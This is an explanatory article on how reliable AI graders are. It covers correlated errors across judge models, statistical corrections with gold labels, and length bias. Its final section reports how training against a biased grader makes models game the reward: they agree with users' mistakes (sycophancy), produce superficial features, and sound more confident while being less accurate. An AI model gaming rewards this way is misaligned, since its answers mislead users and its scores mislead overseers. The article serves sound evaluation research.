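Comparing graders can reveal leniency, which testing a grader with padded answers cannot. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) gave ten models the right answers to 600 difficult exam questions and had them mark responses as correct or incorrect. The models were 96.5% accurate on average, but they made different kinds of mistakes. On questions where almost all of them agreed, Gemini 3.7 Flash erred only by accepting wrong answers, and GPT-5.5 only by rejecting right ones.

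The same experiment would have missed most errors that the judges shared. For 553 of the 600 questions, Vaugrante and Hagendorff treated the judges' own near-unanimous verdict as correct, so a mistake that nearly every judge made would have counted as accurate.

### What a majority vote removes

Developers often combine several graders into a panel and take the majority verdict. If three graders each err on 20% of pairs, independently of one another, the majority is wrong when exactly two of them err or when all three do:

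3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4%

If the graders instead share one bias that causes all their errors, they get the same pairs wrong, and the majority vote is still wrong 20% of the time.

Most real panels probably fall in between. Suppose a shared bias makes all three graders wrong on 10% of pairs, and each errs independently on one in nine of the remaining pairs. Each grader's error rate is still 20%, but the majority's is 13.1%. Adding more graders of this kind brings the majority's error rate closer to 10%, but never below it.

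### Estimating accuracy from agreement

If graders' errors are independent, their agreement reveals how accurate they are, even without gold labels. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed the classic method for medical records, where several observers may describe a patient differently and nobody knows the true description. Applied to graders, it works as follows:

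1. Guess the correct verdicts, for example by majority vote.
2. Estimate each grader's error rates by comparing its verdicts with the guesses.
3. Guess the correct verdicts again, giving more weight to the graders that now seem more accurate.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the estimates stop changing.

A simpler calculation for three graders shows why agreement is informative. If graders 1 and 2 are right with probabilities p₁ and p₂, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

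a₁₂ = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

This rearranges to 2a₁₂ − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1). Combining the equations for all three pairs of graders gives

(2p₁ − 1)² = (2a₁₂ − 1)(2a₁₃ − 1) / (2a₂₃ − 1)

The right-hand side contains only rates of agreement, which a developer can count. If every pair of graders agrees 68% of the time, the formula gives p₁ = 0.8. It also allows p₁ = 0.2, so the developer must assume that the graders do better than chance.

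Graders that share a bias agree more often, so the formula overestimates their accuracy. The table shows the results for three graders that are each right 80% of the time.

| Share of each grader's errors that all three make | Agreement between two graders | Majority wrong | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 10.4% | 80% |
| Half | 82% | 13.1% | 90% |
| All | 100% | 20% | 100% |

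The estimate can even rank the graders in the wrong order. Suppose two graders share a bias, make identical errors and are right 80% of the time, while a third lacks the bias and is right 90% of the time. The biased graders always agree with each other, and each agrees with the third on 74% of pairs. The formula then estimates that the biased graders are 100% accurate and the third is 74% accurate. A developer who weighted their votes by these estimates would ignore the only grader that could have exposed the bias.

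Hui and Walter's method from 1980 needs only two graders, but they must grade two groups of outputs. A veterinary study, *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations*, sets out how it works for disease tests. For graders, the two groups could be outputs from a strong model and a weak one. If p is the share of valid outputs in a group, t₁ and t₂ are the shares of valid outputs that each grader accepts, and f₁ and f₂ are the shares of invalid outputs that each accepts, then

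share that both accept = p × t₁ × t₂ + (1 − p) × f₁ × f₂

There are six unknowns because p differs between the groups. Each group supplies three separate rates (both graders accept, only the first does, or only the second does). Together, these rates are just enough to solve for all six unknowns.

This requires each grader to be equally accurate on both groups, which fails if a grader favours one model's style. It also requires conditional independence. *Evaluating Diagnostic Tests With Near-Perfect Specificity* explains that once you know a subject's true status, one test's result must give no further information about the other's. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* gives two common reasons medical tests break this rule: they measure the same thing, or some cases are harder for every test. Both could easily apply to language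 models that learned from similar text.

The methods may still be worth using. A simulation study, *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, found that wrongly assuming independence biased the estimates, but that treating one imperfect test as the truth was much worse. A developer who uses the strongest available judge as an answer key is treating one imperfect test as the truth.

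### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on the multiple-choice questions of HELM, a Stanford benchmark. When two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. Some of the excess may come from wrong options that would seem plausible to anyone, but the overlap was also larger for models from the same company and for more accurate models.

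Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied how such similarity affects grading. Two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right, so they corrected for this:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two models of the same accuracy would agree if their errors were unrelated. For two models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions, chance agreement is 0.8² + 0.2²/3, or 65.3%. If they actually agree 80% of the time, their similarity is 0.42. The full measure uses the probabilities the models assign to each option instead of only their final answers.

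Nine judges then marked written answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers. The more similar a model was to the judge, the higher its score, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of this correlation reflects accuracy, since better models deserve higher scores and also resemble a good judge more closely. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlations fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. But the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the test, scoring 51% against the smaller Qwen model's 41%.

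A judge can favour a similar model even without recognising a familiar style, because it will mark a wrong answer as correct if it would give the same answer itself. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern when they used one model's answers as the key for marking others. This inflated the scores of models less accurate than the one that supplied the key, especially those from the same company.

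Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that mistakes became more alike as accuracy rose, even between models from different developers. Newer models seem to share errors too. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 shared consistent wrong answers 3.54 times as often as they would if their errors were independent.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what such overlap does to a panel. Nine judges from seven model families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen. Kohli converted the average correlation between the judges' errors, r, into a number of independent votes:

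effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With k = 9 judges and a correlation of r = 0.391, the panel was worth 2.18 independent votes. At that correlation, an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 2.6. The table includes a repeat of the test on another collection of sentences (SNLI), a task about choosing the likelier explanation (AlphaNLI), and pairs of answers where one is known to be better (RewardBench).

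| Task | Effective votes | Best single judge | Panel majority | Predicted if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 84.2% | 77.7% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 91.2% | 88.7% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 95.5% | 92.7% | 99.5% |

Even when all nine judges agreed on an MNLI item, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Asking them to reason step by step raised the correlation between their errors to 0.456.

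Nine is too high a standard for this panel, because some questions are hard for everyone. Kohli estimates that ten human labels on the MNLI items are worth 5.8 votes, though the judges still fall well short of that. The comparison with the best judge is also harsh, since a developer needs gold labels to know which judge is best. Kohli's error rates imply that the average judge was right on 67.5% of the MNLI items, so the panel beat a randomly picked judge by about 4.5 percentage points.

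Adding more judges barely helps. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested 32 models on the same three sentence tasks. By a similar calculation, the whole panel was worth only 1.97 to 2.23 votes.

More complex ways of combining the votes have also had little success. On MNLI, Kohli found that Dawid and Skene's method was right 70.7% of the time, slightly less often than a plain majority vote. *AGORA* (2026) uses a more elaborate statistical model to combine judges' ratings. Across 100 randomly chosen panels, it matched human ratings better than standard methods did, but the paper acknowledges that the result inherits any bias all the judges share. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) models the links between judges instead of assuming they are independent. This could help when a few judges tend to make the same mistakes.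 But no way of combining verdicts can reveal a preference for long answers that every judge shares, just as one judge's verdicts can't reveal its own length bias.

### Certifying a minimum of shared error

Checking whether graders contradict themselves can prove that two of them share some errors, even without gold labels. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) pairs each claim with its opposite, such as the claims that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. Exactly one claim in each pair is true, so if two graders each accept both claims, they have both accepted the false one, whichever it is.

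Suppose two graders judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In six of those 10, both graders also accept the true claim. The developer can count these six without knowing which claim is true, and so can certify a shared error rate of at least 6%. In the other four, both graders reject the true claim. Gorbett and colleagues call this a shared flip, and it looks exactly like two correct verdicts. They prove that nobody can raise the certified minimum from the unlabelled verdicts alone without further assumptions.

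Gorbett and colleagues asked 15 open models whether individual claims were true. At first, contradictions exposed 71% to 98% of the false claims that two models both accepted. This was partly because the models tended to say yes to everything, so they often accepted both claims in a contradictory pair. After the researchers adjusted the cut-offs to remove this tendency, contradictions exposed 78% of the shared errors on simple factual statements but only 30% to 45% on the other three datasets.

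On those three harder datasets, 8% to 37% of what a typical pair of models both accepted was false, but contradictions showed only that at least 2% to 11% was false. Dawid and Skene's method was an unreliable substitute. On claims about film reviews, the true rate of shared error was higher than the method's implied maximum for 51 of 78 pairs of models.

The certified minimum can be zero for a consistent bias. If two graders prefer the longer answer, both will accept "the longer answer is better" and reject "the shorter answer is better", so every resulting error is a shared flip. Training graders to be more consistent would also lower the certified minimum, even if they shared as many errors as before.

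### Which biases a varied panel reduces

Panels work best on biases that differ between their members. Vaugrante and Hagendorff compared judges' ratings of sentences' sentiment and toxicity, on a seven-point scale, with the average ratings of 10 to 15 people. Each model had its own tendency to rate too high or too low. Averaging three judges built on different models reduced the average deviation from the human ratings by 37% for sentiment and 35% for toxicity. If the judges' biases were unrelated and equally likely to go either way, averaging three judges would reduce the deviation by about 42%, so most of this bias was probably not shared.

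Self-preference should also shrink on a varied panel, because each judge favours a different model's answers. If each of eight judges ranks its own answer 1.22 places too high, as Ansari and colleagues found on average, this raises the answer's average rank across the panel by only about 0.15 places. Vaugrante and Hagendorff report that a 2024 study by Verga and colleagues found less self-preference with a panel of smaller, varied models. But a panel can't remove a preference that all its members share, such as the liking for one Qwen model's style that Fein and colleagues found in all five of their reward models.

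Repeated runs of one model do not give a panel of graders enough variety. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimated error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 within panels made entirely of one Qwen3 model. It also found that mixing model families under the same prompt did not make the graders' errors independent.

Choosing models from different companies helps little. In Kohli's panel, the average error correlation was about 0.44 for judges from the same company and 0.39 for judges from different ones, and the most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies. Gorbett and colleagues studied simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations to predict whether a claim is true. Pairing classifiers from different model families instead of the same one reduced their error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims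 that both classifiers accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

The reason is that shared error depends on accuracy as well as correlation. If two graders have error rates p₁ and p₂ and their errors have correlation r, then

both wrong = p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two graders each have a 10% error rate, lowering the correlation between their errors (r) from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share of cases both get wrong from 4.2% to 3.3%. Keeping r at 0.36 but lowering both error rates to 7% reduces that share to 2.8%. A more varied panel can therefore make more shared errors if its new members are less accurate.

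Choosing graders with different training histories might matter more than choosing graders from different companies, but the effect of training history is harder to isolate. After controlling for company and accuracy, Kim and colleagues found that open models with the same base architecture chose the same wrong answer about 8 percentage points more often than models with different architectures. Models with the same architecture often share training data, so this doesn't show whether the architecture or the data caused the overlap.

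Graders that work in different ways can still make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared LLM judges with two "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted verdict without writing any reasoning. When a decision model called Jev was confidently wrong, the LLM judges gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. For the other decision model, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. Larger models from the same companies repeated these errors.

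Some of these errors may reflect different rating conventions. On most of the graded scales, the human raters followed each benchmark's original instructions, while the models used new rubrics and usually gave lower scores. This difference in instructions would make the models agree with one another and disagree with the human labels even if they applied their rubrics correctly.

Giving a grader different information may help more than switching to another company's grader. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, planted 46 faults in three programs and compared the tests a coding agent had written for its own work with tests written by a separate verifier. A verifier that started without the coding agent's conversation or tests caught more of the faults. Using a verifier from another company did not increase the number caught. The study tested software checking, so the result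 may not carry over to graders of essays or advice.

A judge with access to tools could add information that the rest of the panel lacks. Several judges reading a program might all accept the same plausible mistake, but a judge that runs the program can check what it does. Neither Kohli nor Rao and Callison-Burch compared judges with and without tools, so their results don't show how much tools would help.

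A developer can also choose panel members whose errors overlap little. Li and colleagues studied 32 judges, starting with panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replacing at most two. The models they removed ranked among the top six for accuracy, and the replacements ranked 15th or lower. The new panels scored 25% to 56% higher on a measure of diversity, and their majority verdicts were 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points more accurate. Replacing strong but redundant judges therefore helped slightly, but the researchers needed human labels to identify them.

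## What can trusted labels show, and what if they share the bias?

A developer who can get a few hundred gold labels can measure a consistent bias directly. They pick some of the graded answers at random, have a trusted source grade them, and compare the two sets of verdicts. They don't have to guess which feature the judge favours, as they would with a targeted edit.

### Correcting a pass rate

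Suppose a judge passes 80% of 10,000 unlabelled answers. On another 400 answers from the same source, the judge passes 79%, but 70% should pass according to the gold labels. The judge wrongly passed 11% of the 400 and wrongly failed 2%, so its pass rate is 9 points too high.

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, subtracts this excess from the judge's pass rate on the unlabelled answers:

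corrected rate = 80% − (79% − 70%) = 71%

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, show that the corrected rate is right on average whatever errors the judge makes, provided that chance alone decides which answers get labels. They also give its variance. If p is the judge's pass rate, n the number of unlabelled answers, m the number of labelled ones, and a and b the shares of false passes and false fails, then

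variance = p(1 − p)/n + [a + b − (a − b)²]/m

In the example, this is 0.16/10,000 + 0.1219/400, or about 0.00032. Its square root is 1.8 percentage points, and multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 3.5 points either way.

The judge's uncorrected rate of 80% has a margin of error of only 0.8 points, but that margin ignores the bias. The 400 labels alone would give an estimate of 70% with a margin of 4.5 points. Adding the judge's verdicts to those labels improves precision about as much as another 255 labels would. Collecting more verdicts would barely help, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the small number of labels.

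A tuned version of the method, called PPI++, gives the judge less weight when its verdicts follow the gold labels poorly:

estimate = gold pass rate + λ × (judge's rate on unlabelled answers − judge's rate on labelled answers)

Setting λ to 1 gives the original formula. The best value in this example is about 0.74, which produces an estimate of 70.7% with a margin of 3.3 points.

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no unbiased correction can reduce the number of gold labels needed by more than half. In the paper's experiments, larger reductions appeared only when leading models judged much weaker ones. A developer grading a new model that may be better than any available judge should therefore expect a smaller reduction.

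*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) sets a minimum of 15 labels for the method, partly because earlier work found that with very few labels, the method could do worse than using the labels alone. With 15 labels, the margin in the example would be about 18 points.

The correction applies only to the average, so the developer learns that about 11% of the answers passed undeservedly but not which ones. If the developer uses the individual verdicts as rewards in training, the model is still rewarded for those answers.

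### Errors that an average hides

A judge can treat some kinds of answer much more generously than others. Suppose the answers in the example divide like this:

| Length and verdict | Share of all answers | Verdicts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Long, passed | 30% | 33.3% |
| Long, failed | 5% | 4% |
| Short, passed | 50% | 2% |
| Short, failed | 15% | 12% |

These errors add up to the same 11% false passes and 2% false fails. But the judge passes 86% of long answers when only 58% should pass, and 77% of short answers when 78% should. Subtracting 9 points corrects far too little for a model that writes only long answers, and unfairly penalises one that writes only short answers. If the judge failed as many good short answers as it passed poor long ones, the average error would be zero and the correction would change nothing.

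The developer can't pick out short good answers and long poor ones before labeling, because only the labels show which answers are good. But they know each answer's length and the judge's verdict, so they can look for poor answers among the long ones that passed and good answers among the short ones that failed.

A random sample of 400 would include about 200 short answers that passed, only four of them wrongly. The developer could instead label 210 long passes, 15 long fails, 100 short passes and 75 short fails, then weight each group by its share of all answers. This reduces the overall margin of error from 3.5 to 2.7 points and gives a more precise estimate for long answers. The best division depends on error rates the developer doesn't yet know, so the developer should label a small random sample first.

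Choosing what to label based on earlier results requires extra care. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most methods assume labels aren't chosen this way, and extends the methods to rankings where they are.

Errors can also cluster in ways unrelated to length. In Zhu's test of Claude Haiku 4.5, the judge made 25 of its 85 errors on just five of the 130 checklist items. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) corrects a judge for many groups of answers at once, such as those from the judge's own model family. The correction's guarantee can cover groups nobody has named, but only if the available representation of the answers captures how the judge errs on those groups.

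### Comparing two models

A correction based on one model's answers may not suit another's. Dorner and colleagues proved that a judge can reverse the ranking of models that are better than it is. Suppose a judge answers 100 yes-or-no questions, gets 80 right, and its answers become the marking key. Models A and B both get the same 80 right, and of the other 20, A gets 5 right and B gets 15. On those 20, the key marks right answers wrong and wrong answers right, so A scores 95 instead of 85, and B scores 85 instead of 95.

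An audit of model A would find that its score is 10 points too high. Subtracting 10 points from both models' scores would leave them in the wrong order, so the developer needs a separate labelled sample for each model.

High agreement between the judge and the gold labels doesn't remove this problem. If they agree on 85% of each model's answers, the judge's pass rate could still be 15 points too high for one model and 15 too low for another. Without further assumptions, the developer could trust the ranking only if the models' true pass rates differed by more than 30 points.

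An older method, the Rogan–Gladen correction, makes it tempting to reuse labels. It estimates how often the judge accepts valid answers and how often it rejects invalid ones, then works backwards from the judge's pass rate:

corrected rate = (pass rate + rejection rate for invalid answers − 1) / (acceptance rate for valid answers + rejection rate for invalid answers − 1)

In the example, the judge accepts 97.1% of valid answers and rejects 63.3% of invalid ones, which gives a corrected rate of 71.7%. If the judge's acceptance and rejection rates were the same for every model, the developer could estimate them once and reuse them in all later comparisons.

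Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that a judge's error rates can differ greatly between the models it grades. Fiedler measured a judge's quality by the formula's denominator, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness. On biology questions with a known answer key, Gemma 4 31B scored 0.53 when judging Qwen 2.5 7B's answers but only 0.18 when judging Gemma 3 12B's. Mistral Large had a similar gap (0.38 against 0.09), so the family link between Gemma 4 and Gemma 3 can't fully explain the difference. In one comparison, using the same error rates for both models put the wrong one ahead with high confidence.

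### When surface features predict the labels

These corrections all assume the gold labels are right. But human annotators can also have consistent biases, which carry over into the corrected rate. If the annotators' pass rate in the example were 5 points too high, the true rate would be about 66%, which is outside the reported range of 67.5% to 74.5%.

Chen and colleagues, whose edits tested whether judges noticed overstated claims, also studied how well surface features predict the labels in public benchmarks. They trained simple predictors to pick which of two answers the benchmark preferred, using features such as length, punctuation, formatting and short sequences of characters. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

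| Benchmark | Source of the labels | Labels predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | How the pair was built | 54.7% |
| RewardBench | How the pair was built | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | How the pair was built | 62.4% |
| MT-Bench | Human votes | 67.4% |

Chen and colleagues describe this as 55% to 67% of the labels in five public sets, but the range covers only four of them, because the fifth, HelpSteer2, rates answers individually instead of in pairs.

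These results show that a judge could match 67% of MT-Bench's human votes without understanding the answers. Reporting that baseline next to a judge's agreement rate would make the rate easier to interpret. The labels may still be correct, since better answers may also be longer or better formatted.

Trying to remove one surface cue can introduce another. According to Chen and colleagues, RewardBench required the preferred answer to be no longer than the rejected one. In the released data, the preferred answer was longer in 40.3% of pairs, so the requirement evidently was not always met. But a grader that always chose the shorter answer would be right in the other 59.7%, which is better than chance. When Bellibatlu and colleagues built JudgeSense, a step meant to balance the lengths of the answers introduced differences in difficulty instead.

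Length probably explains much of why MT-Bench's votes are predictable. Bellibatlu and colleagues report that voters chose the longer answer in roughly 70% of usable comparisons. Their selection of votes may differ from the one Chen and colleagues used, but choosing the longer answer seems to predict the votes about as well as using many surface features.

### Is a preference for length a bias?

If users prefer longer answers, a grader that also prefers them may be predicting their choices correctly. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) proposes a way to remove length bias, but acknowledges that people often value detailed explanations and sometimes ask for longer answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes two attempts to remove the influence of length from reward models. Both made the models worse at predicting human preferences overall and more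 than doubled their failure rate on questions where annotators favoured the longer answer.

*Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) points out that when a judge and a person disagree, the person may be the biased one. It argues that developers should still correct the judge towards human preferences if the aim is to match people. On this view, a preference for length that the judge shares with people is not an error.

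The opposing argument is that people don't always choose the answer that serves them best. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), a study of clinical answers, found that preferred answers were systematically longer, but preference was negatively associated with safety-critical quality. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites evidence that annotators reward answers that match a user's beliefs, sometimes over truthful ones. Few people would say that agreeing with a user's mistake makes an answer better, even if the user likes it.

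In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how strongly length affects expert choices. They prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to produce legal work at three levels of quality (excellent, good and intermediate), then asked practising lawyers to choose one answer from each pair. The lawyers chose the answer intended to be better 66.9% of the time. Always choosing the longer answer would have been right in 99.3% of comparisons, because the prompts for better work also produced longer work.

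To separate length from intended quality, the researchers took 300 comparisons involving an excellent answer and regenerated the weaker answer. If the original weaker answer was 400 words shorter than the excellent one, they aimed for a new version about 400 words longer. Twelve of the original lawyers then judged the new pairs and preferred the excellent answer 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3% with the original pairs.

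Yang and colleagues estimated the effect of length with two equations, where L is the contribution of length and Q is the contribution of everything else:

70.3% = 50% + Q + L

43.7% = 50% + Q − L

Solving the equations gives L = 13.3 points and Q = 7.0 points. Length therefore accounts for about two-thirds of the lawyers' original 20.3-point advantage over guessing. Everything else accounts for the remaining third, but that share is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 6% to 57%. The equations also assume that rewriting the weaker answer changed only its length.

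That assumption is the main obstacle to calling the effect a bias. A longer version may contain more useful analysis, and Yang and colleagues note that good legal work often needs space for unusual cases and detail. But they suggest that the lawyers, who typically spent less than two minutes on a comparison, may have used length as a shortcut.

As with other features, whether favoring length is an error depends on the criterion. A grader that predicts which answer users will choose should account for their preference for length, but the same preference causes errors when the grader judges whether medical advice is safe. Developers should therefore define the criterion before they collect labels, and shouldn't present agreement with users' choices as evidence of safety.

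A fixed bonus for every extra word would probably be wrong even if the aim were to match users' preferences. *Cheems* (2025), a guide to building Chinese reward models, found that people tended to prefer the longer answer when the difference in length was moderate but the shorter one when it was very large. In the data studied by *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), preferred answers were only slightly longer on average, and length alone was not enough to identify them.

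### Labels that do not depend on preference

Some labels come from a source other than a person's opinion of an answer. The table compares four such sources.

| Source | What it can test | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable answers | Whether the final answer matches a known one | Clarity, usefulness and questions with many good answers |
| Executed code | Whether a program passes its tests | Readability and behaviour the tests do not cover |
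| Planted errors | Whether a grader notices a known fault | Kinds of fault that nobody planted |
| Later outcomes | What happened after someone used the answer | How much of the result was due to the answer |

*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) used checkable answers because existing benchmarks mainly measured whether judges shared human preferences. Each pair contains a correct and an incorrect answer, so a judge that prefers the longer answer makes a mistake whenever the incorrect one is longer, even if most people would have chosen it too.

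But many tasks have no answer key, including most of the questions in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). A good result in maths is weak evidence that a judge will grade essays accurately, because a judge's quality can vary widely even between subjects that have answer keys. In Fiedler's results, Gemma 4 31B scored 0.64 on the quality measure described earlier when judging Gemma 3's maths answers and 0.18 when judging its biology answers.

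Tests that run code can check much longer pieces of work, but only against the requirements written into them. Passing them doesn't show that the code is readable or easy to maintain, so developers who want labels for code quality may have to go back to human or AI graders. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), only 15 of the 54 items used to test judgments of code quality had scores from human experts. A model calibrated on those scores labelled the other 39, so a grader's agreement with its labels could reflect biases the two models share.

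Planted errors can test a judge on open-ended answers without asking anyone which answer they prefer. In Zhu's science answers, a distractor replaced an omitted checklist statement 65% of the time. Each distractor was on the same topic and about as long as the statement it replaced, but did not make the required claim, so a judge could not spot the omission from length alone. The other omitted statements were not replaced, so the number of sentences still had a correlation of 0.63 with the correct score.

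A carelessly built dataset can contain much stronger clues to the right answers. Chen and colleagues tested one dataset in which the labels depended on how the texts had been generated, and their predictor, which used only surface features, chose the right answer in 99.6% of pairs. A developer who plants errors should therefore check whether a simple predictor can find the altered answers from surface features alone.

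Later outcomes are closer to what users ultimately care about, but they depend on more than the quality of an answer. Yang and colleagues decided against using court results to measure the quality of legal briefs, because a side can lose with a strong brief if its facts are bad, or win with a weak one if the law clearly favours it.

Random assignment would help separate the effect of the brief from the strength of the case, but it might require a large study. If better briefs raised the chance of winning from 50% to 55%, researchers would need about 1,560 cases in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also have to wait for the courts to decide.

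### When no trusted label exists

For some work, the only possible labels are human preferences. If the judge and the annotators both favour long answers, more labels from the same annotators would make the estimate more precise without revealing the shared bias.

The developer can still check parts of an answer. For example, they might not be able to label a legal argument as good or bad, but they could check whether the cases it cites exist. Like targeted edits, these checks provide evidence about particular errors but not about the argument's overall quality.

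Collecting labels in different ways can also help expose bias. Some annotators could compare full answers while others compare concise versions that an expert has confirmed contain the same points. If the two groups prefer different models, presentation has influenced the labels. Even if they prefer the same model, they may share some other bias.

Finally, the developer can report how much bias in the labels would change the conclusion. Suppose the corrected pass rates are 71% for model A and 66% for model B. If the annotators favour model A's style by more than 5 points, model B is better. The lawyers' preference for length suggests such a bias is plausible, although their 13-point effect came from choices between answers and may not apply to pass rates.

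## Do optimisation pressure and a look inside the grader reveal what its verdicts hide?

Developers who train a model against a grader can watch what the model learns to do. If its answers keep getting longer, the grader may be rewarding length, even if nobody thought to test for that. Developers can also look inside the grader for the features that determine its scores.

### How training magnifies a small bias

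During training, a model typically writes several answers to each question, the grader scores them, and the training step makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Solving a hard problem earns a high score, but the model may rarely manage it. It can agree with the user or add a paragraph on almost every question, so a small bonus for either pushes the model in the same direction over thousands of training steps. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) also argue in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that models drift towards superficial features because these are easier to produce than better reasoning.

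Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the size of this effect. Training usually includes a penalty for moving far from the starting model. Under ideal conditions, the trained model's probability of giving an answer is then proportional to

(starting probability of the answer) × e^(t × score)

where t is the optimisation pressure. Suppose a grader adds half a point to answers that agree with a user's mistake, and that agreeing and correcting answers otherwise earn the same range of scores. The bonus multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(0.5t). The table shows the share of answers that agree with the user for two starting models.

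| Pressure (t) | Model that starts at 20% | Model that starts at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 29% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 65% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 97% | 13% |

The model that starts out agreeing with mistakes 20% of the time ends up agreeing with them almost every time. The model that starts at 0.1% barely reveals the grader's bias until the optimisation pressure is high, and a model that never agreed with mistakes would not reveal it at all. Training can therefore expose a grader's bias only towards something the model already does at least occasionally.

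Shapira and colleagues also measured the bias in public reward models. They took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored them. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. The researchers then had a different model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of candidates grew, the winning answers agreed with the user more often on the questions where agreeing answers had scored higher, and less often on the others. These two shifts partly cancel out, so a developer who tracked only the overall rate of agreement could miss them.

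### Someone has to notice the drift

The grader's scores cannot reveal that a model is exploiting a bias, because they also rise when the model improves. Someone has to notice that the answers have changed, as happened when mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT's responses rose by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces most of these mentions to "Nerdy", an optional personality that accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. That is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI then compared training outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs from the same task that mentioned neither. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality consistently favoured the outputs with creatures, and OpenAI later removed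 that signal.

Goblins in a model's answers are easy to notice because few users ask for them. A gradual increase in length or confidence is harder to interpret, since better answers may also be longer or more confident. The increase shows what the grader rewards, but a developer needs a separate measure of quality to tell whether the grader should reward it.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton used such a measure in a 2022 study, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. A large reward model stood in for human raters, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on its verdicts. As they optimised answers against a small model, the large model's scores rose at first and then fell, but the small model's scores kept rising and so showed only improvement.

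### Penalising one bias can make another worse

Once developers notice a drift towards longer answers, they may simply penalise length. *Reward Bias Substitution* tested this by training Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, on general user requests. The grader was the same Skywork reward model in which Wang and colleagues had found a preference for triple spaces. The reward was

reward = grader's score − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

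The researchers set λ to 0, 4 or 8 and trained the model four times at each setting. They then tested it on multiple-choice questions (MMLU) and on trivia questions that it had to answer in its own words (TriviaQA). On the trivia questions, the model also stated how likely its answer was to be right.

| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
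| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |

Without a penalty, the answers grew slightly longer, although a 256-token limit during training left them little room to grow. The stronger penalty shortened the answers as intended and left multiple-choice accuracy intact, so a developer who checked only those two results would have called the penalty a success. But the model got many more trivia questions wrong while sounding slightly more confident, and its confidence became a poorer guide to which answers were right. How often it abandoned correct answers when a user questioned them did not change significantly.

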